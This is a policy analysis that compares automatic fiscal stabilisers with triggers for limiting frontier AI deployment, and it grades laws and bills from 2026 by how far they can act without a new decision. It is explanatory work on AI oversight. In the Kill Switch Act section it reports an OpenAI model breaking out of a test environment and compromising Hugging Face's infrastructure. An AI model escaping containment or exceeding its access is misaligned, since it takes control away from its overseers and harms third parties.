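# Automatic limits on AI deployment: which triggers can act without a new decision, and how they can be gamed

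## What an automatic stabiliser is and what an AI version would copy

An automatic stabiliser is a tax or spending rule, already in law, that cushions the economy in a downturn without a new decision. Income tax and unemployment benefit are the standard examples. People who lose income owe less tax, and many of those who lose their jobs can claim benefits, so households have more to spend than they otherwise would. In a boom, the same rules hold spending back.

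The idea might carry over to frontier AI, the most capable current models. A deployer is a company that runs such models for customers or its own staff. It decides how much of a model's work to supply, how quickly to expand and whom to serve. A deployment throttle is a limit on any of these that can tighten by degrees. Governments and companies could tighten it case by case, or write a rule in advance that tightens it once a monitored number, such as unemployment or computing power used, crosses a set threshold. Economists have long experience with such rules in fiscal policy, including rules that failed.

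### How taxes and benefits cushion a fall in spending

*Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget*, a report by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), defines automatic stabilisers as the parts of federal revenue and spending that rise or fall with the business cycle without a change in the law. In a slump, wages and profits fall, so tax receipts fall too, and more people qualify for unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes. CBO estimates the size of the effect from the gap between actual output and the most the economy can sustainably produce, and the gap between actual unemployment and the rate that would remain if demand were normal. When both gaps are zero, the stabilisers have no effect on the deficit. When the economy is running above its sustainable level, they reduce the deficit, and CBO projected that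 they would do so by $124 billion in 2024.

The textbook multiplier illustrates the mechanism. Suppose households spend a fraction c of each extra dollar of after-tax income, and the government taxes all income at a flat rate t. If a firm cancels $100 of investment, the people who would have earned that money lose $100 of income. With c = 0.6 and no tax (t = 0), they cut their spending by $60. That lowers other people's income by $60, so those people cut their spending by $36, and so on. The total fall in output is 100 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 100/(1 − 0.6) = $250.

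With t at 0.3, the first group still loses $100 before tax, but its tax bill drops by $30, so it has only $70 less to spend and cuts spending by $42. The next cut is about $18 instead of $36. Each round is c(1 − t) times the one before, so the total fall in output is the initial fall multiplied by 1/(1 − c(1 − t)). Here that is 1/0.58, so output falls by about $172, which is $78 less than without the tax. The treasury loses about $52 in revenue. Benefits work the same way. If every lost dollar of earnings also brings in 10 cents of benefit, the effective t is 0.4 and output falls by about $156. A stabiliser of this sort reduces the fall in output but doesn't prevent it.

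In simulations by the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, automatic stabilisers offset 60 per cent of shocks to household disposable income on average across 23 members. The simulations appear in *Economic Downturns* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. This cushion is largely accidental, because it comes from the structure of the tax system and the safety net, which governments built for other reasons (Andersen, *Automatic stabilizers*).

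### Continuous rules and triggered ones

Income tax adjusts to each person's earnings without a trigger. A worker whose hours fall pays less tax, a neighbour on full hours pays the same as before, and the national effect is the sum of millions of such adjustments. Blanchard and Summers (2020), in *Automatic Stabilizers in a Low-Rate Environment*, call stabilisers like this purely automatic and distinguish them from "semiautomatic" ones, which are tax or spending measures that start when a statistic crosses a threshold. In *Fiscal Policy as a Stabilization Tool*, Blanchard calls changes in taxes or transfers "quasi-automatic" when an aggregate variable triggers them.

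The main American example is Extended Benefits, which dates from 1970. Most states pay ordinary unemployment benefit for up to 26 weeks, and the programme adds 13 to 20 weeks in states where unemployment has passed set levels. According to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from the Washington research centre Equitable Growth, flawed triggers have left the programme with a very limited role in recessions, and Congress has had to pass temporary expansions nine times. Economists have tested triggers that would start the programme earlier.

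A deployment throttle would need an explicit trigger, as Extended Benefits does. A tax bill shrinks automatically when pay falls, but nothing in a deployer's ordinary dealings with its customers reduces supply as unemployment or danger rises. Somebody has to choose a statistic, set a threshold and specify the response. The response can still be graded once the threshold is crossed, and the best recent study of a triggered stabiliser examines a rule that combines a threshold with a graded response.

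### A simulation of the last two recessions

Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession*, asked how the last two American recessions would have gone if Congress had passed no stimulus laws and an extra stabiliser had instead run alongside the existing taxes and benefits. The extra stabiliser sends payments to households, much like the cheques of 2020 and 2021. It starts when the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point higher than it was three months earlier. Because the figures come out a month late and the payments take another month to arrive, households get the money two months after the rise. Payments run at 1 per cent of GDP for each percentage point of unemployment above the pre-recession level, enough to fill roughly half of the shortfall in output. They stop when unemployment drops below 5 per cent.

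Dynan and Elmendorf start with what actually happened to the economy, subtract the estimated effect of the enacted stimulus laws, and convert the result to monthly figures. They then add the stabiliser month by month. Each payment raises output, which lowers unemployment, which reduces the next payment. They use CBO's estimates that a dollar paid to households adds 83 cents to output in normal times and 49 cents at the height of social distancing. The toy economy above, with its 30 per cent tax, would give about $1.03 instead of the normal-times 83 cents.

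Unemployment, in per cent, comes out as follows.

| Fourth quarter of | Actual | With the stabiliser | If multipliers are half as large | If multipliers are half as large again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| 2010 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| 2011 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| 2020 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 2021 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 2022 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

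After the 2008 crisis, the rule keeps unemployment about half a point lower than it was under Congress's response, with no effect on inflation. It spends $2.8 trillion, against Congress's $1.3 trillion, because it keeps paying until after mid-2015. In the COVID recession, the rule spends $1.9 trillion where Congress spent $5.1 trillion, and unemployment is more than a point higher throughout. Inflation is lower, though, with the core rate, which leaves out food and energy, at 3.3 per cent at the end of 2022 against an actual 5.2. A version with payments twice as large costs $3.3 trillion and brings unemployment down almost as fast as Congress did, while keeping inflation on the same low path.

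Most of the rule's benefit came from its formula for the amount and its condition for stopping, and little came from speed. In the COVID case, the rule would have made its first payment in May 2020, after Congress had passed a $1.7 trillion relief act in March. The rule gained by continuing to pay after 2010 and by tapering in 2021, when Congress enacted another $1.9 trillion. A throttle's designers would therefore do well to spend as much effort on the formula and the stopping condition as on the starting threshold.

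Dynan and Elmendorf acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain. If payments raise output by half as much as they assume, the gain in jobs after 2008 disappears, as the table shows. If the economy in 2021 had more slack than they assume, so that extra demand raised output more than prices, core inflation at the end of 2022 is 4.5 per cent and the rule's main advantage in that recession mostly disappears. The stabiliser would have done nothing for the mortgage market in 2008 or for public health in 2020. Dynan and Elmendorf also chose their thresholds after both recessions were over and tried no others.

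### The case for acting automatically, and the case against

A government that acts by decision needs time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. The private committee that dates American recessions typically announces the start of one several months late, because it waits for figures that it will not have to revise. Once legislators have agreed on a response, agencies may have to start from nothing to deliver it. GAO reports that in 2020 the Treasury sent relief money to states and cities while it was still drafting the conditions, and went through three versions of its guidance and eight of its answers to common questions. A rule already in law removes the delay in agreeing on a response and lets officials prepare in advance to carry it out. It can do little to help them notice the problem sooner, since the data still have to arrive.

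However, the people who write a rule cannot foresee every situation in which it will operate. In March 2020 anyone could see that much of the economy was about to close, but no official statistic showed it yet. Also, when unemployment rises because a war or an epidemic has cut supply, extra spending pushes up prices, but a rule tied only to unemployment would trigger the spending anyway. Dynan and Elmendorf cite an estimate that swings in demand explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in unemployment two years ahead, which leaves 20 to 40 per cent to other causes. An AI throttle tied to unemployment would have a cruder version of this problem, because a banking crisis unrelated to AI could tighten it.

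Rules also give false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending out payments when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The measure reached 0.53 in July 2024, stayed above the threshold through September, and fell back to 0.43 in October. In June 2025, GAO still listed the 2020 recession as the most recent.

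How much these objections matter depends on whether legislators act after the rule triggers. Blanchard and Summers looked at the recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007 and found that Congress did eventually act in each, though late in the first case and partly for unrelated reasons in the second. A triggered measure can be short and strong if legislators can be relied on to follow it with their own measures; otherwise it has to last for the whole slump, along with any errors in its design. The same question seems to be the right one for AI, though there is not yet a comparable record of past episodes to help answer it.

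The same economists have begun to apply the idea to AI, but only to fiscal policy. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through four scenarios for the next 30 years without attaching probabilities to them. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the harshest, it adds a full point a year, unemployment ends up 2 points higher, 4 per cent of the adult population leaves the labour force, and the whole gain goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. They then ask whether policymakers should wait until the effects are clearer. Waiting lets policy fit the problem, but data take time to collect and politicians take time to agree. Much of the policy debate about the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing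 jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, came after the harm had set in. In the harshest scenario, those who have gained may also be strong enough by then to block a response.

Among other things, they suggest legislating triggers now. Congress could pass a law under which help for displaced workers begins if unemployment stays above a preset level, or the government starts buying shares for the public if capital's share of national income passes a preset level. They leave open what the consequences would be if such triggers misfired, and they do not examine regulation of AI at all. They come closest to discussing a throttle when they remark that some supporters of a tax on computing power want it to slow the industry so that society has time to adjust. Their triggers would compensate people for what AI does to the labour market, whereas a throttle would use the same statistics to justify a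 much larger intervention, one that acts on the supply of AI itself.

Relying on the existing stabilisers is also an option, but a weak one. Equitable Growth notes that unemployment insurance is meant to support people through a temporary slump, not a lasting change in which jobs exist. The insurance excludes most gig workers and many new entrants to the workforce. In 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost three-quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied.

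### Five conditions and four parts

Tax stabilisers work reliably because of features that are easy to overlook, since nobody had to add them for that purpose. Checking any proposed AI rule for the same features is useful.

1. The rule is already law. Tax rates and benefit formulas are on the books before the downturn, so there is nothing to negotiate when it comes.
2. The data arise from routine administration. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects earnings data as people are paid and passes them to the department that runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The department cuts the payment by 55 pence for each pound earned, and no one has to commission a study.
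3. The machinery to act exists. Universal Credit claims went from nearly 3 million to nearly 6 million in the year from February 2020, and the system coped without major changes because people could already claim online.
4. No single person can move the total. Some taxpayers misreport their income, but each of them changes one tax bill in a labour force of about 170 million. Frontier AI has a handful of large deployers, and one company's figures could shift an industry total.
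5. The effect reverses by itself. As incomes recover, tax receipts rise and benefit claims fall, without anyone having to announce that the emergency is over.

Extended Benefits meets most of these conditions but has still disappointed, because a rule that is able to act can have its threshold in the wrong place. The checklist covers only whether a rule is able to act.

A throttle has four parts, each with a counterpart in the simulated stabiliser. The indicator is the quantity the rule is based on; Dynan and Elmendorf use the unemployment rate. The trigger is the change in the indicator that activates the rule, in their case a rise of half a percentage point in three months. The limit is the restriction that then applies, such as a cap on the computing power a deployer may use for inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions); its counterpart in the stabiliser is a payment.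 The release condition determines when the limit is loosened.

Designers who copy from income tax are most likely to forget the release condition, because income tax doesn't need one. A release condition is also harder to write than it looks. Dynan and Elmendorf end their payments when unemployment falls to a fixed 5 per cent, rather than to the more obvious pre-recession rate, because unemployment might never return to that rate if the economy had been overheating before the recession or had changed since. AI could cause such a change. If it permanently raises the indicator, a throttle that loosens only when the indicator returns to its old level will never loosen.

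## Which AI rules and proposals can act without a new decision

Suppose a regulator caps the computing power that a deployer may use for inference. Lawmakers could provide for tightening that cap in four ways.

- Under a self-executing rule, the cap falls by a tenth on the day official unemployment passes 8 per cent, and nobody has to approve the cut.
- Under a lapse-by-default rule, the deployer's permit for its current volume ends on 31 December unless the regulator renews it.
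- Under guided discretion, unemployment above 8 per cent obliges the regulator to publish, within a month, either a lower cap or its reasons for leaving the cap alone.
- Under a standing power, the regulator may lower the cap whenever it sees fit, and until then the power has no effect.

These four grades of automatic action differ in what happens if every official involved does nothing. The self-executing rule still tightens the cap, and the lapse-by-default rule still ends the permit on its date. Under guided discretion or a standing power, the cap stays where it was. With guided discretion, the regulator has visibly broken a duty, while inaction under a standing power may go unnoticed.

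In the AI laws and bills of early December 2026, the rules that can act without a new decision mostly trigger reports, audits and tests. Nearly every rule that could take a model off the market or slow its spread requires a decision by an official or a judge.

### Thresholds that bring reports and tests

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the clearest self-executing rule now in force. Once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread across the EU's market or harm the public on a large scale. No official has to designate the model first. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep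 the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission then decides.

None of these duties caps how many people may use the model or how fast the developer may sell it. The duty to reduce risks could lead a developer to hold a model back, but the developer picks the measures. The Commission has a standing power to go further and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

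California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and control catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and have a similar design. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) summarizes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident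 reporting. A state could enforce a limit on deployment if a company wrote one into its own framework, but the company chooses the wording and can revise it.

Training computation would make a poor trigger for a throttle even if lawmakers attached a limit to it. It is a running total, so a model that has passed 10²⁵ operations stays past it. It also doesn't change with the number of people using the model. Lawmakers chose it to decide which companies a law covers, and it suits that purpose because a developer can calculate it before release and no official has to estimate how dangerous the model is.

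The FRONTIER Act would add the same kind of rule to US federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also need a published framework and an annual audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period would have to retain a licensed outside evaluator with access to its internal records at any time.

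These duties would accumulate without anyone having to decide. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, which would narrow coverage, but lowering them would take a new law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls FRONTIER "a visibility bill at heart", which fairly describes everything in it that happens automatically.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry. A permanent ban has no degrees and no condition for lifting it, so it isn't a throttle. Someone would also have to establish that a particular system was superintelligent, which is much harder than counting training operations.

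### What the bills allow to expire

A licence to run a frontier model that expired each year unless a regulator renewed it would be a strong automatic limit. Officials could tighten the limit by doing nothing, and the company would have to make the case for continuing. Such licences are rare in AI proposals, and the leading federal bills do not centre on them. Several bills do contain expiry dates, but they apply to things other than a licence to run a model.

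Under the July text of FRONTIER, a restriction on a model would expire unless the Secretary of Commerce acted again. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, or for 90 days on a full written finding, and could renew the 90-day order only on a fresh finding. Keeping a dangerous model restricted for a year would require one 45-day order and then four 90-day orders.

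The expiry date is sensible because an emergency order could otherwise become permanent through neglect. Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company has met them or the risk has passed. Most of the other proposals lack a proper release condition like this. But the expiry date also means that the government must act again to keep a restriction in place, so a throttle modelled on FRONTIER would loosen by default.

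An earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could then have regulated again, but no restrictions would have tightened until they did. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. This oversight programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site.

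The nearest match is Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act. According to *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, an article on the bill's critics, AI companies could apply for temporary relief from federal laws that hampered their testing of new products. This relief would end by default, but it is an exemption from existing laws, so a company that didn't need it could deploy a model without applying.

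Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model. If officials did nothing, a new model would therefore stay off the market. That is the right default for a throttle, but it helps only before release. Any later tightening would need a new decision unless approvals had an end date. Limiting approvals to one year, for example, would make the Act a lapse-by-default rule, a small change to the text that would greatly affect the companies.

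### Duties to respond

Guided discretion is nearly as rare, though some proposals include part of it. Under FRONTIER, an outside evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The Secretary would have no deadline for deciding. Congress would receive every order the Secretary issued and a twice-yearly report on the use of this power, but the Secretary would not have to publish reasons for declining to act on a referral. One more sentence requiring the Secretary to answer each referral publicly within a fixed number of days would give FRONTIER full guided discretion.

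The EU's AI Act similarly lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a formal alert about a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides whether to use its powers to investigate.

Other bills would only set up monitoring. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. Its sponsors were responding to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This tracking would produce an indicator that lawmakers could later attach a trigger to.

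### Powers to stop a model

American officials have already restricted frontier models without a published trigger. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary 30-day window for government review before release. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing and used a classified benchmarking process to determine which models it covered. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it.

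Within weeks the government took another route and ordered the shutdown of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, on national security grounds (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the government used export controls against Fable, which the White House had not previously considered for this purpose, so the industry could not reasonably have expected them. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a limited group that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did so under pressure from the administration.

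So discretion can be fast, which weakens one of the usual arguments for automatic rules, but it is also very hard to predict. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the administration still had not released its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Outsiders also cannot tell when officials have let a dangerous model through, because there is no published threshold to compare it with. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to create a legal power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Those checks would make the power more accountable, but it would still be a standing power.

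Three federal bills, FRONTIER, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would put such a power into statute. According to Hashim and colleagues, the early December 2026 versions of all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden parts of those state laws. None of the bills has been enacted, and because the current Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

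The revised FRONTIER bill is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The numbers in its July text are not automatic triggers. The Secretary could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined partly as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Because this harm has not yet happened, an official has to forecast it, and the developer can dispute the forecast at a hearing where the Secretary bears the burden of proof. An unemployment trigger set at 8 per cent, by contrast, needs only a published figure from the statistics office.

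The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, uses harm that has already occurred as its trigger. TechRepublic reports that it would cover companies earning at least $500 million from the relevant technology and models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. If a model escaped its developer's control, or its unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, the Department of Homeland Security could order the developer to slow the model or shut it down. The bill would also require developers to build the shutdown mechanism in advance.

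Of the federal bills, this one comes closest to having all the parts of a throttle: an event that investigators can largely verify, a limit with degrees, and a ready means of applying it. The department would still decide whether to act. Replacing "could order" with "must order" would remove that choice, but the limit would still not take effect until the department issued the order. To make the rule self-executing, the bill would have to require the developer to slow or stop the model as soon as one of those events occurred. Even then, the limit would come only after a model had escaped control or done serious harm. On 21 July, just before the bill appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the bill's three conditions, that incident came closest to meeting the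 one for loss of control.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced an outline on 19 November 2026 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues report that the Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

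Unlike its two rivals, the draft would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on what they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Once set, such a bound could work without a new decision. If CAISI barred a company from more than doubling its training computation in a year, the company would have to stop at double without a further order. The draft would let CAISI set a bound but would not require it to set one when an indicator crossed a threshold. The bound would apply only to developing new models, so a company could still sell an existing model as widely as it liked.

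Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

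The draft would require several steps before a model could be limited. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the companies' models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce would then decide whether to petition a federal court and would have to make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

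FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft bill define the danger in almost the same words and set almost the same numbers. But FRONTIER lets the Secretary stop a model while the developer contests the order, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to win the dispute first.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft had the court weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He thought the draft probably made it harder than it already was to get a court order against a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators would need no licence, so they would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Since the draft would also override state frontier laws, only Congress could have strengthened the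 rules later.

Anthropic replied that it had openly advocated the draft's policies since June. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling them "sensible policies" on which Congress should act. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

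There is a stronger argument for going through the courts than the one Anthropic gave in its public reply. The company had just lost the use of two models to an order it could not have foreseen, issued under a power designed for something else, so it had reason to want a judge involved before the next order. But the critics are right about the drawback. A limit that needs an evaluator's finding, a department's petition and a judge's ruling, each based on a forecast, is very far from an automatic stabiliser. Anthropic's draft does not try a self-executing rule, which would also address the company's worry, because an official cannot single out one company if the threshold is public and applies to all of them.

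### Automatic help for workers and the pace of rollout

Proposals about jobs allow much more automatic action. Broadly, they automate help for workers, though not fully, and leave the pace of AI rollout to later judgement.

According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026, would automatically raise the maximum duration of unemployment benefit from the usual 26 weeks to 52 once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. Workers displaced by technology could also receive up to 26 further weeks of support while they retrained, whatever the national unemployment rate. A companion proposal would tax data centres, but neither measure would slow the supply of AI.

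The 8.5 per cent threshold is high. American unemployment was above it at the end of 2009 and 2010 but not at the end of 2020. Blake thought the bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee. Democrats take control of Congress in January, as Hashim and colleagues note, so a reintroduced version should have a better chance.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* outlines "adaptive safety nets", under which cash payments, training and wage insurance (a top-up for people who have to take a lower-paid job) would expand automatically when disruption from AI passed defined thresholds. It names no indicator or number for these thresholds. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so the omission is not a serious fault. None of the 20 ideas would slow the rollout of AI when a threshold was crossed,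 and one of them, a "right to AI", would widen access. The list includes audits and plans for containing dangerous models, but it doesn't connect them to the labour market.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) gives the most detail. It has three tiers, with the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger".

At about 5 per cent unemployment, Anthropic would give more people investment accounts, fund training and wage insurance, and offer tax credits to companies that retain and redeploy workers. At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance, add help for the hardest-hit industries, and make monthly payments to people who had run out of benefits or could not find a first job. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and larger-scale redistribution, possibly including a basic income, though it does not yet advocate specific policies for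 this.

Most of this would not happen automatically, despite the word "trigger". The tiers are scenarios that Anthropic wants governments to prepare for, and "about 10 per cent" is too imprecise to set off a payment. "Historical peaks" is even less precise, since American unemployment reached 14.8 per cent in April 2020 and roughly 25 per cent in 1933. Anthropic also expects policymakers to judge, within each tier, whether they need the measures in the next one. Only the unemployment insurance proposals include automatic action. Anthropic suggests reforming the trigger for Extended Benefits so that the extra weeks start automatically and uniformly across states, and extending the duration further at the highest tier as conditions worsen.

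One passage in the framework comes closer to a throttle on the pace of rollout than anything else a frontier developer has proposed. If disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, "at the levels described in Tier 2", Anthropic would support regulations and incentives for companies "that manage the pace of displacement". This sets a rough threshold of around 10 per cent unemployment, and Anthropic itself would bear some of the cost.

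But the passage contains no rule. Anthropic lists no pace measure among its Tier 2 interventions, which are all forms of income support and retraining. It proposes no size for the limit, no body to impose it and no condition for lifting it. It also doesn't specify who would have to slow down. Managing the pace of displacement could mean limiting what AI developers supply or paying employers to keep their staff, as the Tier 1 tax credits would. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, leans towards measures aimed at employers. It says that policymakers "will also need to consider" the pace of rollout if AI becomes a general substitute for labour, and its example is incentives for companies to manage displacement gradually.

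Self-interest may partly explain why the same statistic would start a payment automatically but only start a discussion about pace. Two of the three proposals come from companies that a throttle would restrict, while taxpayers in general would fund most of the payments. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Wyden has no models to sell and doesn't propose a throttle either. Neither do the safety groups that have pressed Congress hardest. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and others set out their minimum demands. These were binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further, and did not include an automatic trigger.

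A better explanation is that extending unemployment benefits and slowing AI require different kinds of proof. Unemployed people need money whether they lost their jobs to AI or to a banking crisis, so a benefit trigger works without anyone knowing the cause. Slowing AI helps only if AI is the cause. A mistaken limit on AI could also do more harm. An unneeded extension of benefits wastes some public money, while an unneeded cut in AI supply could disrupt companies that have built the models into their operations, a worry that TechRepublic raises about the Kill Switch Act. These are good reasons to require a better indicator than the unemployment rate alone before limiting AI, but weaker reasons to have no rule at all. Officials who wait for proof of the cause will also have to design the limit, get the authority to impose it and set up the means to enforce it after the damage has begun.

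### The rules by grade

The bills in the table would have the effects shown only if Congress passed them. FRONTIER appears under three grades because its parts work differently. Its entries follow the July text.

| Grade | Rule or proposal | Trigger | What follows | Who must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-executing | EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk (in force) | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Nobody, unless the developer claims an exception |
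| Self-executing | California SB 53 (in force); New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Size of training run and company revenue | Safety frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Nobody |
| Self-executing | FRONTIER Act, coverage tiers (bill) | More than 10²⁶ training operations, then revenue and spending | Reports, audits, outside evaluation | Nobody |
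| Self-executing | Wyden benefit extension (bill) | Unemployment at 8.5 per cent | Benefits for up to 52 weeks | Nobody |
| Self-executing in aim | OpenAI's adaptive safety nets (idea) | Thresholds not yet chosen | Cash, training, wage insurance | Lawmakers, who would have to write the rule |
| Lapse-by-default | SANDBOX Act waivers (bill) | End of the waiver | Suspended federal rules apply again | Agencies, which grant the waivers |
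| Guided discretion, in part | FRONTIER Act, evaluator's referral (bill) | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Referral within 72 hours | Commerce Secretary, with no duty to answer publicly |
| Standing power | EU AI Act, restriction or recall (in force) | Commission's judgement of the risk | Limits on a model's availability | European Commission |
| Standing power | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (bill) | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction, which itself lapses after 45 or 90 days | Commerce Secretary, again at each renewal |
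| Standing power | MONITOR Act (bill) | Developer seeks to release an advanced model | No release without approval | Regulator |
| Standing power | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Official judgement of danger | Blocked release, or bounds on the growth of capabilities | Commerce Secretary for blocking; CAISI for bounds |
| Standing power | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Slowdown or shutdown | Department of Homeland Security |
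| Standing power | Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Blocked release or use | Commerce Department, then a federal court |
| No rule yet | Anthropic's economic framework, pace of displacement | Disruption at about 10 per cent unemployment | Company's support for regulation and incentives | Lawmakers, on every part of the design |

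## What the indicators measure, who produces them and how late they arrive

Lawmakers could tie a throttle to six kinds of indicator: the computing used to train a model, the volume of work that deployed models do, scores on capability tests, incident reports, company revenue or spending, and labour-market data. Dynan and Elmendorf could build their stabiliser on one official monthly statistic, but no AI indicator is as convenient. Each has its own errors and delays even if everyone reports honestly, and deliberate distortion would add to them.

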